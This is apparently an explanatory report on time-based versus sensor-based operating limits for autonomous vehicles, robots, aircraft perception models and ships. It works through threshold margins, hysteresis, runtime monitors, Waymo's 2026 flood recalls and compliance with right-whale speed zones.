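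Events are one of the better uses of a time-based limit, because the organisers fix the programme in advance and the crowd more or less follows it. The closure can still end too late or too early. If fog grounds the aircraft at an air show, the crowd may go home at noon while the streets stay closed to robotaxis until 6 p.m. If the display runs late, the streets reopen just as everyone is leaving. Organisers can easily reduce the risk of reopening too early by setting the closure to end an hour or so after they expect the crowd to clear.

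The closure also affects trips in progress differently from a closing time. A car on its way to Fisherman's Wharf at 10 a.m. can stay on the road but must end the trip somewhere else, and the transport agency warned passengers that their trips might be cut short. Because the booking software has the closure times beforehand, it can offer a drop-off point outside the boundary when the passenger orders the car.

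Staffing limits are simpler to set by the clock because people already work scheduled hours. Since July 2026, California DMV has required makers of lighter driverless vehicles to certify that they run a telephone line for emergency services whenever a vehicle is on a public road, with enough staff to answer within 30 seconds. If a company can staff the line only from 5 a.m. to 1 a.m., it can offer service only within those hours. The clock has almost no proxy error here because the limit and the roster follow the same timetable. Someone may still call in sick, so the fleet also needs a rule for when the line is unstaffed.

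### Limits on how long people may work

Drivers and pilots have worked under limits on their hours for decades. Under the US hours-of-service rules, a truck driver carrying freight may drive for at most 11 hours, all within 14 hours of coming on duty, and only after 10 consecutive hours off. The driver must take a break of at least 30 minutes after 8 hours of driving. These limits are meant to reduce the risk from fatigue, with hours since the last long rest serving as a proxy for how tired the driver is.

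Like Tesla's closing time, this proxy can be wrong in both directions. A driver who slept badly may be dangerous in the second hour of a shift, while one who slept well may be alert in the twelfth. The 14-hour period also keeps running while the driver waits. If a warehouse takes five hours to load the truck, only nine hours remain for driving, which can lead the driver to hurry. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which writes these rules, plans to roll out pilot programmes in 2027 to try out changes, and has pre-tested the procedures for them, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA advances hours of service pilot programs for truck drivers* (2026).

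Airline rules reduce the error by varying the maximum length of duty with the time it starts, and pilots can still look up the limit in a table. In the United States, a two-pilot crew that reports between 7 a.m. and noon for one or two flights may be on duty for up to 14 hours. If the crew reports between midnight and 4 a.m., the maximum is 9 hours. A separate limit restricts flying time to 8 or 9 hours, also depending on the start time. Regulators shortened night duty because people are sleepier in the early morning hours even when they have rested beforehand.

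An airline can also ask to replace parts of that table with a fatigue risk management system. The system collects data on crews' sleep and alertness on a route, predicts fatigue under a proposed schedule, and keeps measuring once the schedule is in use. The Federal Aviation Administration approves it only if it is at least as safe as the standard limits. This approach suits a long route that exceeds a fixed limit by half an hour but gives the crew a good night's sleep at the right time. But it depends on honest reports from tired people and on a regulator with the skill to judge the data. An inspector can check a fixed limit with only the start and end times, which is why the table remains the default.

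### Duty limits when no human drives

Removing the driver has a large commercial effect. A trip of 1,200 miles at 60 mph takes 20 hours of driving. A lone driver needs about 31 hours to complete it: 11 hours of driving, 10 of rest, 9 more of driving and two half-hour breaks. A driverless truck could finish in 20 hours plus fuel stops. *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports industry representatives' claim that such trucks need no mandatory rest breaks and can run nearly 24 hours a day.

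That is plainly true of the machine's need for sleep, but the law is less settled. FMCSA announced in 2018 that it would no longer assume a commercial driver to be human (Claims Journal, *Self-Driving Semis Get Boost in U.S. Autonomous Vehicle Policy*, 2018). In 2026 the regulations still rested on that assumption, according to Lockridge's *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* (2026). FMCSA had scheduled a proposed rule on driverless trucks for August 2026 but had not published it when the transport department released its national strategy on 3 September. In late October, Land Line's *Flurry of rules from FMCSA headed your way?* (2026) still listed the proposal as pending. The proposal may not settle the matter, since Lockridge includes hours of service among the questions that driverless trucks raise, but not among the subjects she lists for possible amendment.

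California has tied its own requirement to these federal rules. In April 2026 the state opened its roads to heavy driverless trucks that meet all applicable state and federal requirements for commercial vehicles, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The regulation that the DMV adopted requires a manufacturer that operates these trucks to certify that it will comply with "applicable hours-of-service regulations" in the federal code.

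What the certificate covers depends on the meaning of "applicable". If the federal limits apply only to human drivers, a truck with nobody at the controls has no limit to comply with, and the certificate covers only the people who sometimes take over. If the automated system counts as the driver, the truck would have to park for 10 hours after 11 hours of driving. California's text doesn't specify which reading is correct, so a manufacturer can sign the certificate without knowing which one a court would adopt. The first reading fits the purpose of the rules much better, because a computer doesn't need a 10-hour rest.

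A bill in Congress (Office of Rep. Fong, 2025) would require the regulations to make clear that rules meant for a human, including hours of service, do not apply while an automated system drives a truck with no human driver on board.

There is more agreement about remote drivers. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Seeks Input on Regulating Autonomous Commercial Vehicle Safety* reports FMCSA's position that hours of service should continue to apply to remote drivers who can take control of a truck. A bipartisan House bill from May 2026 would likewise keep remote staff who do the driving under the existing federal rules, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. This makes sense because a driver gets tired at a desk just as in a cab. The limit then applies to the person, not the truck, so on the 20-hour trip a second remote driver can take over from the first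 while the truck keeps moving.

People who ride along are harder to classify. According to FreightWaves' *Driverless trucks debated ahead of proposed regulations*, the truck maker Navistar agreed that time at the controls, in the seat or remotely, should count as driving, but argued that someone on board who only inspects the cargo should not count as a driver. A person might also drive for part of a trip and rest in the cab while the system drives. Experiments are needed to determine whether that rest is as good as rest in a parked truck. FMCSA has planned a driving-simulator study of this arrangement, partly to help it judge requests for relief from the hours-of-service rules.

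A driverless truck may still need a limit on how long it operates, for reasons unrelated to sleep. When a human driver stops to rest, somebody has a chance to notice a soft tyre or a dirty headlamp. A driverless truck can run around the clock without those checks unless its operator schedules stops for them. The operator should base the interval between stops on the hazard, and can use the stopping-distance formula to do so.

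A truck travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 4 m/s², needs 12.5 + 78.1 = 90.6 m to stop. If its clean sensors detect an obstacle at 120 m and dirt on a dry road reduces that range by 2 m an hour, the range falls to the stopping distance after 14.7 hours. The operator might therefore require cleaning every 12 hours, when about 96 m remain. On a road wet with salty slush, the loss might be 6 m an hour. The range would then fall to the stopping distance in just under 5 hours, and after 12 hours it would be only 48 m.

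## Writing limits by sensed conditions

A driverless truck could measure its own detection range and stop for cleaning whenever dirt reduces that range to nearly the truck's stopping distance, rather than every 12 hours. A condition-based limit like this depends on sensors, software and often a radio link, and a fault in any of them can stop the limit from working.

### From measurement to action

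Consider a small driverless bus that must not drive in thick fog. Its fog limit works in six steps:

1. Measure: a sensor shines a beam of light into the air and records how much of it the droplets scatter.
2. Estimate: software converts the scattered light into a visibility in metres.
3. Compare: the software checks the estimate against the trigger threshold.
4. Require persistence: the estimate has to stay below the threshold for a set time, say 10 seconds, before anything happens.
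5. Act: the bus drives to a stopping place and waits.
6. Resume: the bus sets off again once visibility has recovered by enough and for long enough.

Requiring several low readings in a row prevents a puff of exhaust from stopping the bus. If 1% of readings are falsely low and the errors are independent, the chance that any three readings are all falsely low is about one in a million. But errors often aren't independent. A dirty lens can distort every reading for hours, and requiring the low readings to last longer doesn't correct that.

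The limit also has to cover missing readings. If the sensor fails and the software keeps using the last value, the bus could drive into dense fog with a recorded visibility of 400 m. It is safer to give each reading a maximum age, such as 5 seconds, and to treat anything older as a crossed threshold.

### Where the information comes from

The bus operator can combine several sources, which differ in range and reporting delay. The delays below are typical orders of magnitude.

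| Source | Coverage | Delay | Common errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-board sensor | The vehicle's immediate surroundings | Seconds or less | Dirt on the lens; no warning of conditions further along the route |
| Roadside sensor or weather station | One fixed point | 1 to 10 minutes | Different conditions a few kilometres away |
| Forecast | A whole district, hours ahead | None, since it comes in advance | Wrong time, place or severity |
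| Human report | Wherever somebody is looking | Minutes to hours | Vague wording; no reports from empty streets |

A delay matters in proportion to how quickly conditions change. If visibility falls by 1 m every second, it can drop by 600 m between two reports from a station that reports every 10 minutes. The station's reports are therefore too infrequent to determine when the bus should pull over, though they can help a dispatcher decide whether to send it out. The on-board sensor can trigger a pull-over, but only once the bus is in the fog.

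A common way to combine sources is to stop when any one reports a problem and resume only when all are clear. This catches more real hazards but also produces more false alarms. If each of four independent sources raises a false alarm on 2% of days, the bus stops needlessly on nearly 8% of days.

### Setting the trigger threshold

Suppose the hazard analysis has established that the bus is unsafe when visibility is below 100 m. If the bus started to react only at 100 m, it would still be moving as visibility fell further. The sensor may also overstate visibility. The trigger threshold therefore needs a margin for each problem:

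trigger = unsafe value + k·σ + r·T

Here σ is the standard deviation of the sensor's error, k is the number of standard deviations the engineer wants to allow for, r is the rate at which visibility falls, and T is the time between crossing the threshold and standing still.

With σ = 10 m and k = 2, the margin for sensor error is 20 m. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the sensor overstates visibility by more than that in about 2.3% of readings. For the second margin, suppose visibility falls at 1 m/s and the bus needs 10 seconds to confirm the reading, 5 to choose a stopping place and 30 to reach it. Visibility falls 45 m in those 45 seconds, so the second margin is 45 m and the trigger threshold is 100 + 20 + 45 = 165 m.

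The rate at which visibility falls is the most uncertain of these numbers. A rate of 1 m/s might be right for fog that thickens gradually over a whole town, but a bus driving into a fog bank loses visibility much faster. At 5 m/s, the second margin grows to 225 m and the trigger to 345 m. If the bank has a sharp edge, no practical margin is enough, and the bus needs either a sensor further up the road or a lower speed in places where fog banks form.

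Averaging can reduce the first margin but increases the second. The mean of four independent readings has half the error of a single reading, which cuts the 20 m margin to 10 m. However, if the readings are 10 seconds apart, their average age is 15 seconds. Visibility falls another 15 m in that time, so the trigger would have to rise to 170 m. With readings 2 seconds apart, the average age is 3 seconds and the trigger drops to 158 m.

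Every metre of margin also rules out some safe operation. On a morning when visibility stays at 150 m, the bus stands idle although it could drive safely. The operator can recover part of the lost operating time by shortening T. If extra stopping places cut the last stage from 30 seconds to 10, the trigger falls from 165 m to 145 m.

### Hysteresis

If the bus resumed at the same 165 m at which it stops, small errors in the readings would make it stop and start repeatedly. For example, if confirmed readings one minute apart were 172, 163, 168, 160, 171, 164 and 170 m, the bus would stop and restart three times in six minutes, though the fog might not have changed.

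Hysteresis, which sets a separate value for resuming, prevents this. The gap between the stopping and resuming values should exceed the range over which sensor error can move the reading while visibility stays constant. With an allowance of 20 m in either direction, that range is 40 m, so the bus should resume at 205 m or more. On the readings above, it would stop once and remain stopped.

A waiting period also helps, because fog can thin for a minute and then thicken again. An operator might require visibility to stay above 205 m for 10 minutes before the bus moves off. The system can take much longer to confirm that conditions are good again than to confirm a danger, because restarting late only causes delay.

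### Rules on variables and rules on sequences

A runtime monitor compares sensed conditions with the limits while the bus operates. The simplest type applies rules to named variables, such as "stop if visibility is below 165 m for 10 seconds". Engineers can read such a rule, test it at its boundaries and certify it, but it covers only conditions that someone thought to name and found a way to measure.

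Some requirements concern the order and timing of events, which a single comparison can't express. Engineers write these in temporal logic, a formal notation with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A rule for the bus could be "always, if visibility falls below 165 m, the bus is stationary within 45 seconds". The monitor checks the bus's response as well as the weather, so it can raise an alarm if the bus detects fog and keeps driving.

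Many temporal-logic monitors also compute robustness, a number for how far the system is from breaking a rule. For the rule "visibility always stays at or above 165 m", robustness is the lowest reading so far minus 165. Successive readings of 210, 190 and 172 m give robustness values of 45, 25 and 7 m, and an operator watching this decline gets a warning before the rule is broken. If the next reading is 160 m, robustness falls to −5 m and the rule is broken.

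These rules need variables, but a camera image has no ready-made variable for whether the gripper is holding the object or the lane is flooded. Developers usually train a separate detector for each such concept, and that detector can itself fail. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose instead comparing the camera image with reference images of the concept, which the engineer supplies. A pretrained vision model converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar scenes. The monitor then measures the distance between the current embedding and the nearest reference embedding.

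In one example, a robot arm must not grasp an object. The reference images show the object ungrasped, and the largest permitted distance from them is 0.409. Over four steps, the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The margin shrinks from 0.082 to 0.006 over the first three steps, then turns negative when the arm grasps the object.

Kapoor and colleagues report that their monitors agreed strongly with monitors that had access to the true state of the scene. They acknowledge that two images can be close in the embedding space and still differ in the respect that matters. They set the permitted distance using conformal prediction, a statistical method whose guarantee holds only if future images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. A monitor calibrated on clear days would therefore lose that guarantee in fog.

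### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that differ from the model's training data, so it needs no list of hazards. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) combined such a detector with two other monitors and tested all three on a model that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft.

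They trained the model on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. Each monitor looked for a different problem:

- The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against a permitted landing cone, for example a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and a roll of at most 10° either way.
- The out-of-distribution monitor measured an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges. It rejected the image if any of these was extreme by the standards of the training images.
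- The out-of-model-scope monitor examined the numbers in the model's last internal layer and rejected detections for which they were unlike those of correct detections in training.

The first two can work before the model processes the image, while the third has to wait for the model. Dario and colleagues counted an image as an error if the model missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. The last column below is calculated from their figures, and the other percentages are shares of all test images.

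| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors let through | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors rejected about half of the errors, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement one another. But the monitors also rejected 31.1% of images needlessly, and they lowered the error rate among accepted images only slightly, to 17.7%. Rejecting images at random would have left it at 20.2%.

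The ODD monitor did little because the model was wrong almost as often inside the landing cone (about 20% of images) as outside it (about 22%), so position and attitude were poor predictors of its mistakes. The written ODD also required clear daylight without fog or rain, but the monitor couldn't check those conditions because the data included no weather readings.

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues degraded the images with fog, noise, blur and excess brightness, at three strengths each. These changes did not affect the recorded position and attitude, so the ODD monitor could not detect them. In the strongest fog, the out-of-distribution monitor missed errors on only 1.2% of images, but it rejected about 95% of all images, most of which the model had handled correctly. At the two higher noise levels, it rejected every image. With a medium-strength frosted-glass blur, it missed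 most of the model's errors. The model erred on 38.6% of images, and the monitor caught errors on only 6.0%.

Dario and colleagues argue that rejecting nearly all corrupted images may be acceptable because such images are rare, but they judge the availability in ordinary conditions too low for safety-critical use. The experiment treated each image separately, so a system that required several suspicious frames in a row before rejecting any might reject fewer good ones. This would help more if false alarms are scattered through a landing than if they come in long runs.

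### Speed and separation monitoring

Speed and separation monitoring, used with factory robots, is a condition-based limit with a published formula for its threshold. The robot slows down or stops as a person sharing its space approaches. ISO published the method in 2016 in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and has since moved it into the main standard for robot installations, ISO 10218-2:2025.

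The controller compares the actual distance between robot and person with a protective separation distance, S. For constant speeds until the robot brakes, the formula is

S = v_h·(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r

The person walks towards the robot at speed v_h during both the reaction time T_r and the stopping time T_s. The robot keeps moving at speed v_r during the reaction time and then covers a braking distance B. C allows for a body part that gets closer before the sensor detects it, such as an arm stretched out ahead of the legs when the scanner is at floor level. Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot. When speeds vary, the standard replaces the products with integrals over time.

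Take a robot arm moving at 1.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 s and braking at 5 m/s². It stops in 0.3 s over 0.225 m. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the standard assumes 1.6 m/s. With C at 0.85 m, roughly an arm's length, and uncertainties of 0.10 m and 0.02 m, the calculation is

S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.1 + 0.225 + 0.85 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 1.985 m

The robot's own movement accounts for only 0.375 m of this. Most of the rest comes from the person's walking speed and reach, which the factory can't reduce. Slowing the robot still helps, partly because it stops sooner and the person has less time to approach.

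| Robot speed | Protective separation distance |
|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 1.99 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.65 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.37 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 1.24 m |

The controller can therefore lower the speed in stages as a person approaches, and stop the arm if the person comes closer than the lowest speed allows. It has little time to check that a reading persists. Waiting another 0.1 s for a second reading at full speed would add 0.31 m to the required distance, because both the person and the robot keep moving. Factories instead accept some false stops, and let the arm speed up again only at a larger distance than the one at which it slowed down.

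A factory could avoid most of this by running the robot fast only after the shift has left. Suppose people work from 07:00 to 17:00, and during those hours the robot moves at 0.25 m/s, with its force limited so that contact does no harm. If output depends only on speed, the robot produces as much in those 10 hours as it would in 1 hour 40 minutes at full speed. With separation monitoring, if people are close for a total of 50 minutes, the robot could run at full speed for the other 9 hours 10 minutes.

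The timetable is also safe only if the room is empty after 17:00. If a technician comes back at 17:20, the robot will be moving at 1.5 m/s and nothing will slow it down. The factory can fit a gate that cuts the robot's power when opened, but the gate switch is a sensor, so the limit then depends on a sensed condition as well as the time.

### Waymo and flooded roads

A robotaxi has a harder measuring problem than a factory robot, because a camera or lidar can detect floodwater without measuring its depth. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, the car detected water potentially too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood carried it into Salado Creek, as Navarro and Clayton reported in *Waymo recalls almost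 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

The first two steps of the chain had worked well enough for the car to detect a possible danger. The failure came at the comparison or the action. Waymo describes the defect as software that "may slow but not stop" for such water on faster roads, but left the form's field for the cause blank. The software may have estimated that the water was shallow enough, or it may have had no rule that required a stop. In either case, a temporal-logic rule like those described above, "always, if the lane may be impassable, stop before reaching it", would have flagged the car's behaviour.

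Outside information was also available. Another empty Waymo car had become stranded in San Antonio floodwater about two weeks earlier, according to Texas Public Radio (2026). FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars after defect allows vehicle to* reported that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area on the day itself.

Waymo added restrictions the same day and decided on a recall four days later. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, all with the fifth or sixth generation of the driving system. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars out of conditions where they were more likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. This limit combined place, time and weather, and it kept the cars away from water they might not stop for. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May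 in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

The opposite error also occurred. Witnesses cited in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* said that in early May a Waymo car in Austin stopped for water on North Lamar and blocked traffic, while drivers in the next lane got through without trouble. Without a good estimate of depth, a stricter rule for stopping will prevent more cars from being swept away but also cause more of them to block passable streets.

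On 20 May the interim restrictions failed in Atlanta. Heavy rain and debris-clogged drains flooded the streets that afternoon, and an empty Waymo car got stuck. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, Waymo said this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before the company's own triggers could take effect. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that weather-service alerts are only one of the inputs it uses (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). The restrictions failed at the measurement step, because the fleet got its information after the streets had flooded. Rainfall was also an incomplete proxy for flooding, since the same rain causes less of it where the drains are clear.

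The margin formula shows why a sudden storm is so hard for a whole fleet to handle. Suppose streets flood after 30 mm of rain, the storm brings 1 mm a minute, and the company needs 25 minutes to end trips and clear the roads. The trigger would be 5 mm, before any allowance for error, and many harmless showers reach that. To avoid stopping for all of them, the company has to rely on forecasts, or each car has to be able to stop safely at the edge of the floodwater.

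By 21 May Waymo had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and San Antonio had been without service since late April, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* also lists Nashville. Waymo made some of these pauses because more rain was forecast, as well as because of floods that had already happened.

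San Francisco had two pauses within a week that November. On the 18th, a day after California barred Waymo's cars from freeways over unrelated incidents, a storm dropped 58.7 mm of rain on the city centre. Waymo had tracked the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but at least five got stuck in flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger waited half an hour before remote staff moved her car to the right-hand lane. Waymo suspended the service at about 11 a.m., after some of its cars had already blocked streets.

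The company was monitoring the storm, so lack of information wasn't the main problem this time. It set its threshold for a full pause too high, or acted on it too late. Reducing the fleet was too weak a response to the hazard. With half as many cars, fewer are likely to meet a flooded junction, but each remaining car is as likely to get stuck as before.

Five days later, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service at 4 a.m., before the bad weather arrived. It cited forecasts of severe storms, "historic King Tides" and public safety advisories, according to WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area ahead of stormy Thanksgiving* (2026). King tides, the highest of the year, can flood low-lying streets without rain, so a limit based only on rainfall would not have covered them. Tides can also be predicted long in advance, so they are a better basis for an early pause than thunderstorms.

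Acting early also had drawbacks. World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務* reported that by Monday the forecast was for less rain and wind than the mayor had first warned of, though the tidal risk remained. The mayor had also advised residents to finish their errands and holiday travel that Monday, the day the robotaxis stopped running.

Waymo has been less precise about when it will resume service. On 18 November it told customers in its app that service would return "when road conditions improve and the forecast looks clear" (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded*, 2026). The cars were back the next morning. The message gave no threshold or waiting period. A more exact rule might require three hours with rainfall below 2 mm an hour, no flood alert for the next six hours, and a report from a staffed car that the lowest streets are clear. Waymo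 did something similar during the San Antonio pause, when it ran test drives with trained specialists on board before carrying passengers again, according to Government Technology.

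## Choosing between a schedule and a sensed condition

A ban on service from November to March would have kept Waymo's cars out of San Francisco's flooded streets, but it would also have stopped service for five months in which most days are dry. A limit based on sensed conditions halts service for far less time, provided the measurement is good and arrives in time. An engineer or regulator can usually judge which kind of limit suits a hazard by asking a few questions in advance.

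### Five questions about the hazard

1. Does the hazard follow the clock? Darkness and rush-hour traffic do, while hail hardly does. To find out, compare how often the hazard occurs inside the proposed hours with how often it occurs outside them. If the two rates are about equal, a time-based limit removes safe and dangerous hours in the same proportion, and the remaining hours are no safer than before.
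2. Can anyone measure it early enough? A fleet that needs 25 minutes to clear the roads can't rely on a water gauge that gives 10 minutes' warning.
3. Does the hazard blind the sensor meant to detect it? Snow can cover the lens of the camera that should detect snow, and a flood can cut the power to a water gauge. A limit with this weakness is most likely to fail when the system needs it most. A clock keeps running in any weather.
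4. What does an unnecessary stop cost? A delivery robot that waits ten minutes brings a parcel late, whereas a ship that slows down may miss its place in port. Hours lost without notice also tend to cost more than hours lost to a timetable, because customers can plan around a timetable.
5. Can an outsider verify compliance? Anyone can check the time, but often only the operator has the sensor readings. A regulator can narrow this gap by tying the limit to a public measurement, such as the visibility that an airport reports.

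The answers can conflict, as they do for pilots' duty limits: fatigue is hard to measure, but a fixed limit grounds some alert crews.

### A worked comparison for fog

Suppose an operator wants to keep a driverless shuttle off the road in fog. Of every 1,000 hours the shuttle could run, 250 fall within a morning window. Fog is present for 30 of those hours (12%) but only 10 of the other 750 (1.3%).

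The operator can ban morning service, fit a fog detector, or do both. The detector stops the shuttle for 95% of foggy time (its sensitivity) and 1% of clear time (its false alarm rate). On its own, it stops the shuttle for 0.95 × 40 = 38 foggy hours and 0.01 × 960 = 9.6 clear hours. With the ban in place, only 10 foggy and 740 clear hours remain, and the detector stops the shuttle for 9.5 of the foggy hours and 7.4 of the clear ones. These figures ignore any grace period for trips still under way when the ban begins.

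| Limit | Hours lost | Foggy hours of operation | Fog as a share of operating hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 4.0% |
| Morning ban | 250 | 10 | 1.3% |
| Detector | 47.6 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Both | 266.9 | 0.5 | 0.07% |

The detector does better than the ban on both counts, with less than a fifth of the lost hours and a fifth of the exposure. To find how poor a detector would have to be before the ban became safer, let s be its sensitivity. It then leaves 40 × (1 − s) foggy hours of operation, and the two limits are level when

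40 × (1 − s) = 10, so s = 0.75

If the ban's window contains a share c of all foggy hours, the ban leaves 1 − c of them uncovered, and a detector with sensitivity s leaves 1 − s uncovered. The detector's break-even sensitivity is therefore c, regardless of how common fog is.

For an operator who cares about the risk on each trip rather than total exposure, a detector with a sensitivity of only 68% would match the ban. This is because the ban also removes 220 clear hours, which makes fog a larger share of the hours that remain.

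Adding the ban to the detector loses another 219 hours of service and prevents 1.5 hours of operation in fog, or 146 hours lost for each foggy hour avoided. Adding the detector to the ban loses 17 hours and prevents 9.5 foggy hours, or fewer than two hours lost for each. An operator with a ban should therefore find a detector easy to justify, while one with a good detector needs a strong reason to add the ban.

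The number of false alarms matters as well as their total length. If the 9.6 hours of false alarms come in one-minute bursts, the shuttle stops 576 times. If it must also wait 10 minutes after each burst before resuming, that adds 96 hours. The shuttle then loses about 144 hours with the detector instead of 48, which is still less than under the ban.

### When failures are not independent

The estimate of half an hour of exposure with both limits assumes that the detector works equally well at all hours. Suppose instead that it detects all the thick morning fog that its developers tested it on, and that the two hours it misses are both thin afternoon sea fog. Its overall sensitivity is still 95%, but the operator now has two hours of operation in fog with or without the ban, so the ban loses 218 hours of service without reducing exposure.

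If condensation on the lens at dawn causes all the misses instead, the ban covers every one of them, and the two limits together prevent all operation in fog. The combined exposure can therefore be anything from zero to two hours with the same 95% sensitivity. To narrow that range, the operator has to measure the detector's sensitivity separately inside and outside the banned hours.

Dependence also limits what a second detector can add. If two detectors each miss 5% of foggy time independently, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of it, or 6 minutes in 40 hours. But suppose that a fifth of each detector's misses have a shared cause, such as ice on both lenses. The share that both miss is then

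0.2 × 0.05 + (0.8 × 0.05)² = 0.0116

or about 28 minutes in 40 hours, nearly five times as long. That is still about as good as one detector with the ban. If either detector can stop the shuttle and their false alarms are independent, the pair loses about 59 hours instead of 267.

However, the share of detector failures that have a common cause is hard to estimate before something goes wrong. If ice disables both detectors all winter, they offer no protection, while the ban still keeps the shuttle out of three-quarters of the fog.

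### Speed limits for ships near right whales

People have used both kinds of limit for years to protect whales from ships and to control the load on power lines. Humans run the systems in both fields, so the results partly reflect what people are willing to do.

Ship collisions can kill North Atlantic right whales, of which an estimated 384 remain. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Amendments to the North Atlantic Right Whale Vessel Strike Reduction Rule* (2022) describes the US speed limits. Since 2008, most vessels at least 65 feet long have had to travel at 10 knots or less in ten seasonal zones along the East Coast. The dates for these zones are based on the whales' past movements.

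Outside those zones and dates, the service, part of the US ocean agency NOAA, declares a temporary zone when observers sight three or more whales close together. From Maine to Virginia, an underwater microphone that picks up whale calls can also trigger one. The zone lasts 15 days, and the service can extend it if whales remain. Slowing down in these temporary zones is voluntary.

Outsiders can check speeds in either kind of zone because most vessels of that length must carry a transmitter that reports their position and speed. *Compliance with vessel speed restrictions to protect North Atlantic right whales* (Silber, Adams and Fonnesbeck, 2014) reports speeds measured remotely on 201,862 trips by 8,009 vessels, nearly every trip that the seasonal rule covered in its first five years.

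NOAA's 2020 *North Atlantic Right Whale (Eubalaena glacialis) Vessel Speed Rule Assessment* put compliance in the seasonal zones at 81% in 2018–2019, the highest level until then, but fewer than a quarter of the largest commercial vessels complied off four southeastern ports. The Marine Mammal Commission (2026), a federal advisory body, reported that only a small portion of vessels slowed down in the temporary zones. Oceana (2023), a campaign group, found that 58% to 70% of vessels were speeding in temporary zones in the Mid-Atlantic and an average of 82% in the southern states.

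The US seasonal zones are mandatory, while the temporary zones triggered by sightings are voluntary. Comparing them therefore can't show whether crews comply less with the temporary zones because of their timing or because they aren't legally binding. Canada has used both voluntary seasonal zones and mandatory temporary ones.

In the Cabot Strait, the main entrance to the Gulf of St Lawrence, Canada asks ships to slow down during fixed periods in spring and autumn. Oceana Canada's *Most Vessels Ignored Voluntary Slowdown Meant to Protect Critically Endangered North Atlantic* (2021) reports that 1,055 of 1,565 transits (67%) exceeded 10 knots in 2020. That share is much the same as in the US temporary zones, although crews in the strait knew the dates in advance.

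Canada also requires ships to slow down in the Gulf's main shipping lanes when a whale is detected there. The Government of Canada's *Canada continues strong protections for endangered North Atlantic right whales* (2026) reports that compliance with mandatory measures exceeded 99% in 2025, compared with close to 75% for the voluntary slowdown in the Cabot Strait.

| | Mandatory | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
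| Fixed dates | 81% (US seasonal zones, 2018–2019) | 33% (Cabot Strait, 2020); close to 75% (Cabot Strait, 2025) |
| Triggered by a detection | Over 99% (Canada, 2025, counted together with fixed zones) | 30% to 42% (US Mid-Atlantic); 18% (US southern states) |

Legal force seems to explain most of the gap. However, Canada's 99% combines fixed and triggered zones. If triggered zones accounted for 5% of the traffic, compliance there could be as low as 80% without pulling the total below 99%. The organizations also measure compliance differently. The National Marine Fisheries Service prefers to count the distance that ships travel at or below 10 knots, while Oceana counts vessels and Oceana Canada counts transits. A ship that speeds for one mile in fifty barely changes the distance figure but can count as noncompliant in the other two.

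Voluntary limits can work when crews have a reason to follow them. The Marine Mammal Commission reports that a US West Coast scheme offering money and public recognition achieved 85% cooperation with a voluntary seasonal limit in 2025. *A voluntary conservation agreement reduces the risks of lethal collisions between ships* describes another success in the St Lawrence Estuary, where the agreement set a 10-knot limit in one area and asked merchant ships to avoid another.

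Some crews may overlook a limit. In a Massachusetts pilot project, automatic radio alerts led 63% of speeding vessels to slow down. An uncrewed ship wouldn't overlook a limit that its software had received, but its owner would still decide whether to program it to follow voluntary limits.

#### What the strike records add

Recorded right whale deaths from vessel strikes fell from ten in the decade before the 2008 rule to four in the decade after it. Serious injuries rose from two to four and lesser injuries from 13 to 24, perhaps partly because researchers were watching more closely.

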